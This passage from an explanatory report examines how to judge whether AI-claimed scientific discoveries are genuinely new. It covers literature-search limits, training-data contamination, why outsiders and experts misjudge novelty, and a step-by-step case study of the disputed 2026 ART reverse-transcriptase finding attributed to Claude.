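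These error rates come from AI research alone, and the libraries were small. Each library used for the disguised papers held at most 20 papers, one of which was the answer. In practice, finding the right paper among millions is the hardest part. Gupta and Pruthi had GPT-4o copy published papers in new words, then tested whether LLMs could recognise the copies. Given both texts, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet recognised about 89% of them. When they had to search for the original, they recognised 69% and 51% respectively. Gupta and Pruthi also tried the plagiarism service Turnitin and the search system OpenScholar on 36 copies, and neither caught any.

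In one test, Shahid and colleagues avoided the search problem by giving each check the same ten papers per idea. Their own check agreed with experts on 81% of 32 ideas, compared with 78% for the filter from Si and colleagues and 47% for the AI Scientist's check. The gap between the first two is one idea, and the people who labelled the test ideas had also written the examples that guided Shahid's check.

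### Models trained before the answer appeared

To find out whether a model could have worked out a result by itself, researchers can test a model whose training data ended before the result appeared.

Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI tried this with a paper on gradient descent, a method that finds the minimum of a function f by taking repeated steps downhill. The paper is about how large the step size η can be if each step must lower f by no more than the step before. The answer depends on L, a limit on how quickly the slope of f can change. The first version proved that every η up to 1/L works and that some values above 1.75/L fail. The second version proved that every η up to 1.75/L works.

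Bubeck gave GPT-5 Pro the first version and asked for an improvement. In about 17 minutes it proved the result for η up to 1.5/L, two-thirds of the way to the best possible limit. The paper was too recent to be in the model's training data, Bubeck saw no sign of a web search, and the proof differed from the one in the second version. This is good evidence that the model worked out the improvement itself.

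However, the model could build on the first version, which posed the question, supplied a proof and showed that the limit could not be above 1.75/L. Bubeck adds that unreleased OpenAI models later derived 1.75/L without seeing the paper. That is a stronger result, provided their training data also ended before the second version came out. Co-Scientist's match with the unpublished answer from Penadés's laboratory is also weaker evidence of a discovery, because an earlier paper contained much of the answer.

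A result can also leak into the training data through a talk, a forum or a thesis that discusses it before publication. Feng and colleagues read Aletheia's reasoning logs to check that it had not copied the four solutions it seemed to have rediscovered. They acknowledge that it could still have absorbed them during training, perhaps from a text that repeated the original. The compound that A-Lab's developers had to withdraw was in the training data, although they had believed it wasn't.

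A test on unsolved problems avoids most of these difficulties, as long as the problems really are unsolved. Even careful lists can include solved ones. *OpenFrontiers* (2026), a collection of open research problems, removed one problem after its answer was found in the literature and reclassified four others that were solved in 2026.

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a test of 68 Erdős problems that were open in August 2026. Bloom chose them as significant and difficult, so they are less likely than obscure problems to have an overlooked solution. The models had no internet access and had to produce proofs in Lean. GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the other four models solved none. With larger budgets and repeated attempts, Astra solved five. Future models may learn these solutions in training, so Epoch AI can leave out any problem solved before a model's training cutoff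 and compare the models on the rest.

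## Why people outside a field misjudge what is new in it

To judge whether a result is new, a person has to know what came before it. Few people who read about an AI discovery attempt a thorough search for earlier work, which can take longer than checking the result itself. They judge by whether the result surprises them, and an outsider's surprise depends mostly on how much they already know about the field.

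Suppose a software engineer reads about two results from AI agents. One agent found that a soil bacterium switches on a group of genes when it runs short of iron. The other made a database faster by keeping recent answers in memory. The engineer has used that trick for years and is unimpressed, but finds the bacterium fascinating. A microbiologist, who knows many bacteria that respond to iron shortage in this way, might have the opposite reaction. Both results are routine, but the engineer recognizes only the second as routine and so concludes that AI is more inventive in biology than in software.

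Formal ratings depend on the rater's knowledge too. *Blind Variation, Selective Retention* (2026), a study of how AI systems generate research ideas, asked five PhD-level researchers to rate AI proposals for non-obviousness. The raters had to consider how easily they could have inferred, from the source paper and their own knowledge of the literature, that the method would work. Someone who had read less could follow the same instructions and rate the same proposal as less obvious.

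Outsiders can also miss what is new. Most people would think it unimportant that AlphaEvolve saved a single multiplication, but specialists knew how long others had been trying to do so.

### What a striking result is worth

In a hypothetical example, companies and laboratories announce 1,000 AI results, of which 100 are new. An outsider finds 90% of the new results striking, but also 60% of the old ones. A specialist who checks the same results judges 90% of the new ones and 10% of the old ones to be new.

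| Test | New results that pass | Old results that pass | Chance that a passing result is new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider finds it striking | 90 | 540 | 14% |
| Specialist's check | 90 | 90 | 50% |

The outsider catches just as many new results as the specialist. The trouble comes from the old results, which are nine times as common. In general,

chance of being new = b × n / (b × n + (1 − b) × o)

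where b is the share of all results that are new, n is the share of new results that pass, and o is the share of old results that pass.

Suppose AI does equally well in biology and software, with 1,000 announcements in each field, 100 of them new results. To a software engineer, who is a specialist in software but an outsider in biology, 630 of the biology announcements will seem new, compared with 180 of the software ones. AI will therefore look 3.5 times as inventive in biology. These figures are invented, but they show that the common impression could arise even if AI had done equally well in both fields.

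The outsider in this example is fairly good at noticing new results. If only 50% of the new results were striking, and still 60% of the old ones, a striking result would have an 8.5% chance of being new, which is lower than the 10% chance for a result picked at random.

The share of new results among all announcements matters just as much. If it were 70%, the original outsider's striking result would have a 78% chance of being new. The share was roughly that high in the July 2026 tally of AI solutions to Erdős problems, although those solutions had already passed some checks. An outsider can look up a figure like this without learning any mathematics.

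### The missing experiment

No published study seems to have tested directly whether outsiders overrate the novelty of AI results. To test this, researchers could collect AI results from biology and software, search carefully for earlier work to establish how new each one was, and ask biologists and programmers to rate the novelty of them all. The cause would lie in the raters if each group rated the other field's results as more novel, whereas higher ratings for the biological results from both groups would point to the results themselves or how people had described them. The researchers could then show everyone the closest earlier work and ask again. Outsiders' ratings should fall further than those of specialists, who would already have known most of that work.

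The closest evidence comes from *CrossTrace* (2026), which introduces a dataset for training models to propose hypotheses. Its author rated 30 AI-generated hypotheses about AI, biomedicine or both, and scored the biomedical ones highest. Reviewers from clinical medicine, AI and computational biology then rated a smaller sample. On a five-point scale for overall quality, they gave the biomedical hypotheses 4.33 and those about AI 3.53.

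The reviewers were more generous than the author. If the author knew less about these fields than they did, the outsider explanation predicts the opposite. But the reviewers' sample included only five AI hypotheses, and the scores appear to be averages over all three reviewers, so each score mixes the views of insiders and outsiders.

Two other studies of AI output don't show how outsiders judge novelty. Bao and colleagues surveyed only insiders. Chakrabarty and colleagues included untrained readers but asked which passage was better, not which was newer.

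### Close and distant judges

The best evidence that distance from a subject changes people's judgement comes from a grant competition. *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) describes an experiment within a medical school's call for research ideas on endocrine (hormone-related) disease. It involved 142 of the school's researchers. Roughly a third had published on these diseases, another third had only published with someone who had, and the rest had no link to the area. Each researcher received a random 15 of the 150 anonymous proposals and rated from 1 to 10 how much impact each would have on patients, care or research.

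Boudreau and colleagues measured each evaluator's distance from a proposal by comparing its subject keywords with those of the evaluator's own papers. The most distant evaluators gave scores about one point higher than the closest ones. Evaluators were assigned at random, so better proposals can't explain the difference. A ranking based only on the closest evaluators' scores would have moved the average proposal by about 32 places out of 150.

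The researchers think specialists see more in a proposal than others do, and that the additional things they see are mostly faults. Any medical researcher can appreciate the promise of a new treatment, but it may take someone who has used the method to know why it won't work. Guessing would have made the distant evaluators' scores more scattered, and they weren't.

This supports the idea that outsiders are too generous, but the evaluators rated impact rather than novelty, and even those furthest from the subject were distinguished medical researchers. An engineer reading about a bacterial enzyme is much further away, and the experiment doesn't show whether the effect keeps growing over that distance.

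### Feeling informed

Outsiders might make fewer mistakes if they noticed how little they knew, but experiments by Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil suggest that people often don't. According to *Understanding, fast and shallow*, participants rated on a seven-point scale how well they understood the workings of 48 things, such as zips and can openers. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of them, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation and rated their understanding again.

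People rated their understanding of how things work lower after trying to explain them. Ratings dropped more for mechanisms than for film plots, facts such as national capitals, or procedures such as cooking pasta. Psychologists call this the illusion of explanatory depth, and they have since found it in experts as well as novices. *The Feasibility of Folk Science* (Keil, 2010) describes lay explanations as coarse and full of gaps, and says scientists may not be so different.

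The participants in these experiments did not judge whether anything was new, but a reader who feels they understand an enzyme after one news story has little reason to ask how many similar enzymes biologists already know.

The way people write about science can add to this feeling. In an experiment by Deena Weisberg and colleagues, described in *Replicating the ‘seductive allure of neuroscience explanations’ effect*, participants read explanations of psychological findings. Some explanations gave a reason, while others just restated the finding, and the researchers added irrelevant neuroscience to some of each kind. People without advanced training preferred the explanations with neuroscience, according to *People’s explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena*. They also tend to prefer longer explanations.

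Plain language has a similar effect. *Information Easiness Affects Non-experts’ Evaluation of Scientific Claims* describes a study in which non-experts read arguments about medical questions, written in either technical or everyday language. Those who read the everyday version agreed with the claims more, were more confident in their own judgement and were less inclined to ask an expert. *A new dimension of simplified science communication* reports that several later studies had similar results.

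Jargon and plain words can both persuade people. These effects are compatible because the neuroscience was a short addition to an explanation that readers could otherwise follow. A press release can easily combine a readable story with a few impressive terms.

### Fluent answers from AI

LLMs write readable prose on any subject, so they could make the problem worse. In two experiments in *Objection Overruled! Lay People can Distinguish Large Language Models from Lawyers* (2024), lay people who didn't know the source were more willing to act on legal advice from an LLM than on advice from lawyers. The results show that people who couldn't check the advice found the LLM's more appealing, not that it was worse.

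*Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (2024) compared an LLM's verdicts on answers about diet and mental health with those of lay users and specialists. Lay users agreed with the LLM 80% of the time, more often than the specialists did. When the researchers told the LLM to judge as an expert would, its agreement with specialists rose and its agreement with lay users fell to 76%. An outsider who asks an LLM whether a result is new may therefore get an answer close to their own first impression. The LLM in this study is now old.

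People who know the subject need less help. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), participants who already knew how to solve a problem could check the AI's answer themselves. Participants overall were less likely to accept a wrong answer when the AI gave points for and against it than when it summarized its reasoning. An announcement that described the closest earlier work alongside the new result might help outsiders in the same way, though the study didn't test that.

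Using AI can also make people overestimate their own ability. HIIT's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* reports an experiment led by Aalto University in which people who used an LLM for reasoning tasks overrated how well they had done. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that people may feel they know whatever they can easily get from a search engine or an AI, which could explain the result.

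Outsiders make similar mistakes about software. Lampa (2026), in *We need more science in the judgment of AI*, complains that people get excited about games an AI model has written from a single prompt, without first deciding what would count as a good result. Someone who has never programmed a game can't tell an original design from one that appears in dozens of tutorials. So not everyone will share the engineer's impression of biology and code, and a person with no training in either field might overrate both.

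In a 2002 talk, the novelist Michael Crichton used the name "Gell-Mann amnesia" for a related habit. Readers notice the mistakes in a newspaper article about their own subject, then trust the rest of the paper. Crichton had discussed the habit with the physicist Murray Gell-Mann and joked that a famous name made it sound more important (quoted in Collins, 2015, *The Gell-Mann amnesia effect*). Rupert (2026) applies the idea to AI, which seems like a genius until people ask it about a subject they know. The habit concerns what people trust as true, not what they judge to be new, and Crichton's term is informal and does not come from an experiment.

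### When specialists get it wrong

Specialists also misjudge some new work. Boudreau and colleagues measured each proposal's novelty by counting how many of its pairs of keywords had never appeared together in the medical literature. Among the less novel proposals, a little more novelty raised the score. But the most novel fifth scored markedly lower, even after the researchers allowed for topic, format and the applicant's publications. This effect was about as large as that of an evaluator's distance, and the researchers found no sign that it differed between close and distant evaluators.

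The researchers suspect that experts misread ideas that don't fit what they know, though they can't rule out that very unusual proposals really are worse on average. If experts do undervalue these proposals, adding more experts won't help, because the new ones will tend to make the same error.

Specialists can also disagree or overlook things. When Shahid and colleagues asked experts to sort 51 research ideas into novel, moderately novel and not novel, the experts agreed only moderately. In four of eight disagreements, one expert had missed details in a paper. Even a rather poor specialist can do better than an outsider, though. If the specialist in the earlier example recognised only half of the new results but still mistook only 10% of the old ones for new, a result they judged new would have a 36% chance of being new, compared with 14% for the outsider.

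It is harder for outsiders to allow for a critic's stake in who came first. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), one of the people disputing Anthropic's enzyme finding is a biologist who says his own team had already made it. A critic like this benefits if others accept his claim. But the people most likely to have found something earlier are those who work on it, so an outsider who ignored everyone with a stake would miss some of the best sources.

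In the grant competition, evaluators' private interests don't seem to have affected the scores. If evaluators had been marking down their rivals, scores should have dropped sharply for the proposals closest to their own work, but scores changed gradually as proposals got closer. The pattern was also similar for junior and senior evaluators. But the evaluators scored anonymous proposals, and they had less to lose than someone whose own discovery is in question.

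### Choosing between two experts

An outsider often hears one specialist call a result new and another call it old. The philosopher Alvin Goldman calls this the novice/2-expert problem. In *Experts* (2001), he asks whether someone who can't judge the subject can still have good reasons to trust one expert over the other. He considers five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, the number of other experts who agree with each, their credentials and reputation, their interests, and their past record.

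Novices struggle to judge experts by their arguments because most of an expert's statements are what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that a novice can't tell whether they are true. A novice can still notice that one expert answers every objection while the other leaves several unanswered, but Goldman warns that a quick, polished reply may just reflect practice at debating. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, expects well-prepared debaters to outshine real experts unless the experts are also good at debating.

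Counting the experts on each side works only if their opinions are at least partly independent. Suppose specialist A calls a result new, and then specialist B does too. The odds that it is new become

odds before × P(A | new) / P(A | old) × P(B | A, new) / P(B | A, old)

where P(A | new) is the chance that A calls a new result new, and P(B | A, new) is the chance that B agrees when A has done so and is right. With the earlier figures, the odds start at 1 to 9 and A's opinion multiplies them by 0.9 / 0.1 = 9, which gives a 50% chance. If B makes an independent check of the same quality, the odds go up another nine times, and the chance rises to 90%. If B just repeats what A says, the last fraction is 1 and the chance stays at 50%.

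The same is true if B agrees with A only 80% of the time, as long as B is equally likely to agree whether A is right or wrong. A hundred people sharing one biologist's post may therefore add no evidence that it is right. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, accepts that siding with the majority is often a bad idea, but argues that the principle behind Goldman's argument isn't true in general. For instance, if people choose carefully whom to follow, their choice is some evidence that the person is reliable.

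Levy also objects that outsiders can't judge how independent scientists are of one another. Scientists rightly rely on each other for data, methods and theories, but how much they should varies by field, so it takes a specialist to tell healthy reliance from groupthink.

Relying on credentials raises a similar problem, since the novice has to decide which institutions and reviewers to trust. Levy notes that lasting disputes usually have people with excellent credentials on both sides.

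Outsiders can find out about an expert's interests more easily. Goldman cites a study of research reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of those with non-profit funding reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. A company that announces a discovery by its own model has an obvious financial interest too. But Levy points out that academic scientists also depend on grants and prestige, and an outsider can't easily tell which interests distort judgement more.

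Goldman thinks experts' past records may be the best evidence of what they know. Outsiders can't yet check a prediction that an eclipse will occur over Santa Fe in 2130, but on the day, anyone there can look up and see whether it was right. An expert who is repeatedly right evidently knows something. Levy replies that in lasting disputes, people also disagree about what counts as a success. When a record is clear enough for anyone to read, people have usually settled the dispute already.

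Levy concludes that Goldman's five kinds of evidence don't give novices a reliable way to choose between experts who disagree. Philosophers call it "epistemic trespassing" when experts try to settle questions outside their own field, and Levy thinks a novice who tries to settle a dispute between experts is at least as unreliable. He thinks people use Goldman's kinds of evidence to extend their trust from sources they already trust to new ones, so the evidence mainly helps those who trusted the right sources to begin with.

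Disputes about novelty are in one respect easier for outsiders to judge than the arguments over climate change and COVID-19 that Levy discusses. A critic who says a result is old can produce an earlier paper, and sometimes anyone can see that it contains the result. After Bloom objected to OpenAI's claim about ten Erdős problems, people without a mathematics degree could understand that others had published the solutions first.

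Sometimes it takes training in the field to see that an earlier result matches a new one. Someone without that training could read Erdős problem 515 alongside the 1984 theorem that settles it and see no connection. An outsider can still ask a critic who says the result is not new for the earlier source, then ask specialists with no stake in the dispute whether that source contains the result.

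## Testing one claim step by step: the enzyme system Claude reported in 2026

Cells normally copy genes from DNA into RNA, a similar but shorter-lived molecule, and often use the RNA as instructions for making a protein. A reverse transcriptase (RT) is an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA instead. HIV uses one to get its genes into human chromosomes, and laboratories use them to make DNA copies of RNA, because DNA is easier to study. Bacteria and phages have RTs too, but biologists know the functions of only some of them.

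The RT in Anthropic's disputed finding comes from jumbo phages. *The biology of jumbo phages* (Van Beljouw and Li, 2026) defines these as phages with more than 200,000 letters of DNA, several times as many as most phages have.

The finding also involves repeated DNA. The most famous repeats belong to CRISPR, a bacterial defense against phages. A CRISPR array is a row of short, nearly identical repeats, with fragments of DNA from earlier invaders stored between them. The bacterium copies the array into RNA and cuts that RNA into short guides. Each guide leads a protein to matching DNA, which the protein then cuts. Scientists turned this into a gene-editing tool by supplying their own guides. Biologists therefore pay attention when they see evenly spaced repeats beside an enzyme, although plenty of repeated DNA has nothing to do with guides.

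### The search and the announcement

Anthropic published *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* on 23 September 2026. The post introduced the company's life sciences group, formed that spring, and its laboratory. The group's scientists had asked Claude to search a huge collection of DNA sequences for new and interesting reverse transcriptases (RTs).

The technical report by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, describes a survey of 1.9 billion clusters of similar proteins. The survey used 949 agent sessions and 215.6 million tokens and took 21.5 hours, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026). The agents gathered more than 200,000 reverse transcriptases (RTs), picked out 3,500 candidate systems, and wrote reports on 20 of them for people to read,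 according to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026).

The announcement was about one of the 20. An agent found a row of evenly spaced repeats while looking at the raw DNA next to an unusual phage RT. *AI智能体自主发现未知酶系统*, an article by 张 (2026) in China's Science and Technology Daily, reports that the agent compared the RT with known families, counted the repeats, searched the literature and passed the case on for human review. In its notes, the agent called the DNA "spectacular" because it could see the repeats "by eye".

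Anthropic named the system ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases. It has three parts: the reverse transcriptase, a partner gene beside it, and a long array of units of about 200 letters each.

Anthropic makes two arguments for the finding's importance, one of them biological. CRISPR, the heat-resistant enzyme behind PCR tests, and restriction enzymes, which cut DNA at particular sequences, all began as oddities found in nature. Anthropic also says that ART's combination of features has turned up in only a handful of other systems, all of them programmable and able to cut, copy or paste DNA.

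The other argument, about method, is that an LLM can notice unexpected features in DNA as experts do, but at a program's scale. Yoon and colleagues present ART as evidence of this. Programs that search DNA databases look for features someone specified in advance, so they miss anything unexpected. Experts can spot the unexpected, but they can't read billions of sequences. The argument about method could be true even if ART turns out to be useless or not new.

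### What is supposed to be new

The enzyme itself isn't new. Anthropic acknowledges that earlier studies had identified the RT, and the DNA was in databases before the search began. The company says that Claude "appears to be the first" to notice the array and the partner protein. An outsider who reads only the headline, with its phrase "novel enzyme system", could easily think that Claude had found a new enzyme.

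As in any search for prior art, it helps to split the claim into parts:

- A row of repeats lies beside this RT.
- A particular partner gene accompanies them.
- The three parts work together as a system.

Anyone who can read a DNA sequence can check the first two, and none of the critics quoted in the press denies them. The third is a hypothesis. The word "system" covers all three, so a reader may be as confident in the hypothesis as in the observations.

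Similar patterns had led to findings before. The MIT laboratory of Feng Zhang, a pioneer of CRISPR gene editing, found the TIGR-Tas systems, which also have CRISPR-like repeats and occur mostly in phages. According to MIT's McGovern Institute, his team found more than 20,000 Tas proteins and used a protein language model to sort them into related groups. The repeats made one group stand out. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has acknowledged that a Stanford team had found a system "in some ways similar" to ART. This kind of pattern was therefore already familiar, and the claim of novelty applies only to this particular example.

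### What Mestre's team knew

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, says his team made the same finding first. He came across these RTs in jumbo phages in 2022, and the team nicknamed them "jumbotrons". "We were aware of these repeats more than one year ago," he told the New York Times, but he had not published any of this work.

Mestre is well placed to recognise the system because he is the first author of *UG/Abi* (Mestre, Gao and colleagues), an earlier paper on a diverse family of bacterial reverse transcriptases involved in defence. In an interview with Anadolu Agency, published by Sabah as *Yapay zekadan 'çalıntı bilimsel keşif' iddiası* (2026), he said the overlap involved the same genes in the same viruses, not just similar families of proteins.

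Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes, suggested that the knowledge was more widespread, telling the Times, "Many of us know about these systems." He may have meant that many people knew about the RTs, which Anthropic accepts, or that they also knew about the repeats and the partner gene, which would largely refute Anthropic's claim. The quotation is too short to tell which he meant.

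Anthropic replied that it was "not aware of any previously published work describing the ART system", which is compatible with everything Mestre says. If his account is right, ART was new to the published record but not strictly new, because somebody already knew about it.

Dated drafts, analysis code or messages to colleagues in Mestre's files could show when the team saw the repeats and whether it had also connected them with the partner gene. Until he releases them, outsiders have only his word, though inventing a claim that his colleagues could contradict would be a considerable risk.

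### Whether the finding could have come from his conversations

Mestre had used Claude heavily during his doctorate, including for code and drafts. He told Anadolu Agency that Claude could also access parts of his research files through Google Drive and Slack. He wonders whether Anthropic used this material to train later models. He says he can't prove it did, and he doesn't accuse the company of deliberately taking his work, but he has stopped using Claude.

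The match between the two findings is weak evidence of copying, because two groups that search the same public databases for unusual phage RTs are likely to find the same genes independently. A shared mistake, or the nickname "jumbotrons" in an agent's notes, would be much stronger evidence, but nobody has reported anything like that.

Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic denies training Claude on any user transcripts and says its molecular biology team has no access to them. If this is accurate, it rules out the routes Mestre has in mind. But outsiders can't inspect the training data, so they have to rely on the company's word, much as they do with OpenAI's denial in the Navier–Stokes dispute.

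The records of the search give some independent support to Anthropic's account. Yoon and colleagues say the session transcripts show Claude identifying ART by examining the DNA directly. They also linked this behaviour to signals inside the model, Mythos 5, that respond to repeated DNA. This evidence makes it less likely that the agent simply recalled an answer, but it doesn't entirely rule out that the model's training made it more inclined to see repeats beside this kind of RT as important.

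A better test would be to repeat the search with a model whose training data ended before Mestre first discussed the repeats with Claude. If the older model found ART, it couldn't have learned about the system from him. If it failed, the result would be ambiguous, because older models are also less capable.

### What the laboratory showed

Human scientists at Anthropic studied the array in *Staphylococcus* cells infected with a phage. The cells made large amounts of RNA from the array, which appeared as separate short pieces. Yoon and colleagues think this suggests that a varied set of RNAs directs the RT, somewhat as guides direct the cutting protein in CRISPR.

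The measurements are far from establishing that idea. The technical report states that its authors "have not shown that the RT is active", so they don't yet know whether the enzyme copies any RNA into DNA. They also don't know what the system does for the phage. None of the experiments shows that ART can edit genes.

Repeats near an RT can be something the enzyme makes rather than something that guides it. Wilkinson, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Phage-triggered reverse transcription assembles a toxic repetitive gene from a non-coding RNA*, worked out how this happens in a bacterial defence system called DRT2. The RT attaches to an RNA made from the DNA next to its own gene. When a phage infects the cell, the enzyme copies part of this RNA into a row of DNA repeats. Together, these repeats form a new working gene, which the cell uses to make a toxic protein as part of its response to the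 infection.

The TIGR-Tas arrays, by contrast, do encode guide RNAs, which attach to the Tas protein. A biologist who knew only that ART has an RT and an array could not tell which of these two systems it resembles more, or whether it works like neither.

A laboratory could make the enzyme and test whether it copies RNA into DNA. It could also identify which RNAs attach to the enzyme, or delete the array or the partner gene from the phage and see whether the phage can still infect its host. If the phage did equally well without them, that would weaken the case that the enzyme, array and partner gene work together, though some genes matter only under particular conditions.

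### Finding the pattern and explaining it

The biologist Lucas Harrington centred his criticism on this gap. In a widely shared post, he argued that spotting an odd group of genes beside some repeats is usually easy, and that a real discovery requires explaining what the system does. The chief executive of the drug company Eli Lilly endorsed the post, according to *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's article. Harrington wants AI companies to set a high standard now so that people will appreciate it when an AI does find a fundamentally new biological mechanism.

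The history of CRISPR supports him to some extent. Japanese researchers described its repeats in 1987 without knowing what they were for. Other scientists first showed by experiment that the repeats were part of an immune system in 2007, and the gene-editing tool came in 2012. Few people would credit the 1987 paper with discovering gene editing.

But the same history is also Anthropic's best precedent, since someone had to notice the repeats before anyone could explain them. Such an observation can itself be a discovery if it is new, true and more than routine. Harrington's argument is mostly about whether this one was routine. If specialists regularly find clusters like ART when they look, a skilled practitioner would consider it routine, even if it later proves useful. Mestre's account also suggests that it was, because his team apparently found the same pattern without using a thousand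 agents.

Yoon and colleagues could reply that a task that is easy for an expert on one stretch of DNA can be impossible on 200,000. This is a good argument that the method is useful, but a weaker one that any single result is original.

### How the work was divided

Anthropic's documents differ on how much people contributed. The post says that the scientists' involvement "was limited to the initial prompt and the lab work". The technical report says that the agents worked without human intervention during the search, until they delivered their written reports. After that, "the authors directed the analysis and Claude wrote and ran the code". Directing an analysis is more than writing a prompt and running experiments, so the post understates what people did. Amodei was closer to the technical report when he wrote that Claude had found the system "mostly, though not entirely".

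Journalists also divided the credit differently. Reuters used the cautious verb "helped" in its headline, *Anthropic Says Claude AI Helped Discover Novel Enzyme System* (2026). Bassi, in *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System* (2026), treated the work as a major advance because the AI had worked mostly on its own, even though ART's use was unclear.

People also shaped the search before it began by choosing RTs, an enzyme family that had already produced several useful tools. Mestre told Anadolu Agency that the problem was narrow and that experts had computed the dataset beforehand, so Claude was working within limits that people had set. He would call the result AI-assisted science even if it owed nothing to his research. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin noted that four of the report's six authors are senior molecular biologists, and said such systems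 are good at "grunt work when orchestrated by experts in the field".

"Grunt work" seems too dismissive a term for the most important part of this case. The agent noticed the repeats without being told to look for them, judged that they were unusual, and checked whether anyone had described them. Gustavo Sudre of King's College London made a similar point, saying that an agent had taken a broad direction and then used its own judgement about what mattered in the data. On the available evidence, Claude made the observation itself, while people chose where to look and were responsible for most of what happened afterwards.

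Measuring how much the people added would require a comparison. Anthropic could give the agents a different enzyme family, or none, and let them run without specialists following up on their reports. If the agents still produced findings that biologists considered worth pursuing, the case for calling the process autonomous would be much stronger.

### One system out of 200,000

The agents had an average of about 1,100 tokens for each RT, which is less than two pages of text, so they can't have examined most of the enzymes closely and must have relied on ordinary programs to sort them. They arrived at ART after discarding a great many others, and any search through 200,000 things will turn up some that look remarkable.

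This doesn't cast doubt on the repeats themselves. Each position in DNA can hold one of four letters, so the chance that two random stretches of 200 letters are identical is one in 4²⁰⁰, or about one in 10¹²⁰. Even if the copies differ somewhat, no search is large enough to find a long row of them by chance.

The size of the search matters more for the idea that the array and the RT belong together. DNA contains many repeats, and some will lie next to an RT by coincidence. If that happened for only one RT in 20,000, a search of 200,000 would still find about ten. The main way to guard against this mistake is to look for the same arrangement in distantly related phages, because neighbouring stretches of DNA tend to separate over evolutionary time unless they work together. Yoon and colleagues describe ART as a family with a "dedicated" partner gene, which implies that they saw the combination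 repeatedly. A specialist in phage genomes would need to judge how distantly related the phages are, and so how strong this evidence is.

Working out the method's success rate requires the results of all 20 reports, but the announcement was about only one, ART. If 15 of the other 19 described systems that biologists already knew or that turned out to be errors in the data, ART would look like a lucky pick. If most held up, that would be good evidence that the agents can tell an interesting candidate from a dull one.

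### Who vouches for it

The technical report's six authors all work for Anthropic, and the company's own laboratory did the experiments. In Anthropic's protein-binder campaign the month before, two outside companies made and tested the designs, so readers didn't have to rely on Anthropic for the measurements. The ART results don't yet have outside measurements. The company also has an interest in showing that its models can make discoveries, particularly in a post that introduces a new laboratory.

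The best-known outside supporter is Feng Zhang, who read the pre-print before the announcement. He called the finding "genuinely intriguing" and said it "merits further investigation". Few people are better qualified to judge, since his laboratory worked out what both TIGR-Tas and DRT2 do. He thought ART was worth studying, but did not claim to have confirmed the finding or to know that it was new. Anthropic also chose to publish his comments in its own announcement, where a company is unlikely to include a lukewarm review.

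Zhang is hard to place on one side of the dispute because he co-authored the *UG/Abi* paper with Mestre and studies the same kinds of system as both groups.

Mestre has the clearest personal stake among the critics, because he could lose credit for years of unpublished work and perhaps part of his doctorate's originality. That is a reason to ask for his files rather than ignore him. The endorsement from Eli Lilly's chief executive publicizes Harrington's argument but adds no new evidence about ART.

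*Anthropic’s announcement of a ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (Hunt, 2026), a CNN story, includes the views of several researchers with no obvious claim to the finding. Aaron Engelhart of the University of Minnesota said the results were preliminary and didn't demonstrate gene editing or explain the mechanism. Sudre, who was more impressed by the agents, said most of the work is in getting from an interesting pattern to useful knowledge.

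Zhang, Engelhart and Sudre agree more than the headlines suggest. All three treat the pattern as real and its function as unknown. The serious disagreements are about whether anyone had noticed the pattern before, how hard it was to notice, and whether it counts as a discovery.

### Developments since October

Anthropic's report appeared on the preprint server bioRxiv on 11 October, so other biologists can now examine it, but it had not passed peer review. Within weeks, *Aptamers as a sandbox for lab-in-the-loop agentic molecular discovery* (2026), a paper from Google researchers, cited it alongside the paper on Co-Scientist. The citation shows that people working on AI agents consider the report relevant, but it isn't a replication and doesn't establish who saw the repeats first.

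As of early December 2026, nobody seems to have published an experiment showing what ART does, and Mestre's team doesn't appear to have published its own account. Identifying a clear function would make the finding more important and would probably weaken Harrington's objection, though whoever identified it would deserve much of the credit. Mestre's dated files could take priority away from Claude, but they wouldn't affect whether the biology is right.

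### What an outsider could find out

Someone with no training in biology could have answered several of these questions in an afternoon. Anthropic's own post says that the enzyme was already known but the system's function was not. The technical report lists the authors' employer and describes the second, human-directed phase of the work. The number of candidates is also public. These facts are enough to correct the most likely misunderstanding, that an AI working alone had found a new gene-editing enzyme.

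Only specialists could judge whether ART differs in an important way from similar systems, whether finding such a cluster is routine, and what the RNA measurements imply. An outsider could follow their reasons once they had given them.

Another claim about AI and phages shows why this kind of knowledge matters. In 2025, Samuel King and colleagues reported that an AI model trained on genetic sequences had designed new, working phages. In *Did AI synthesize novel viruses?* (2026), the blogger eukaryote, who has an academic background in phages, disputes that they were new. The post compares the work to training a language model on 15,000 poems, including 134 copies of *The Rime of the Ancient Mariner*, then giving it the poem's opening and asking for a long poem about a man who kills an albatross. An outsider can understand the comparison, but judging whether it is fair requires knowing how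 much phages normally differ from one another and how close the designed ones were to those in the training data.

Even phage specialists could not settle some questions about ART, because the answers depend on what is in Mestre's unpublished drafts or Claude's training data. Only the people who hold those records can provide those answers, and an outside auditor would have to confirm them.

### Questions for any claim

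The same questions apply to most announcements of an AI discovery:

1. What exactly is new, and which parts were already known?
2. Did anyone know it earlier, in print or out of it?
3. What has a test shown, and what do the authors only suspect?
4. Which choices did people make before, during and after the AI's work?
5. How many candidates did the AI go through, and what happened to the rest?
6. Who confirms the result, and what do they gain if others accept it?
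7. Which of these answers can an outsider check, and who could check the others?

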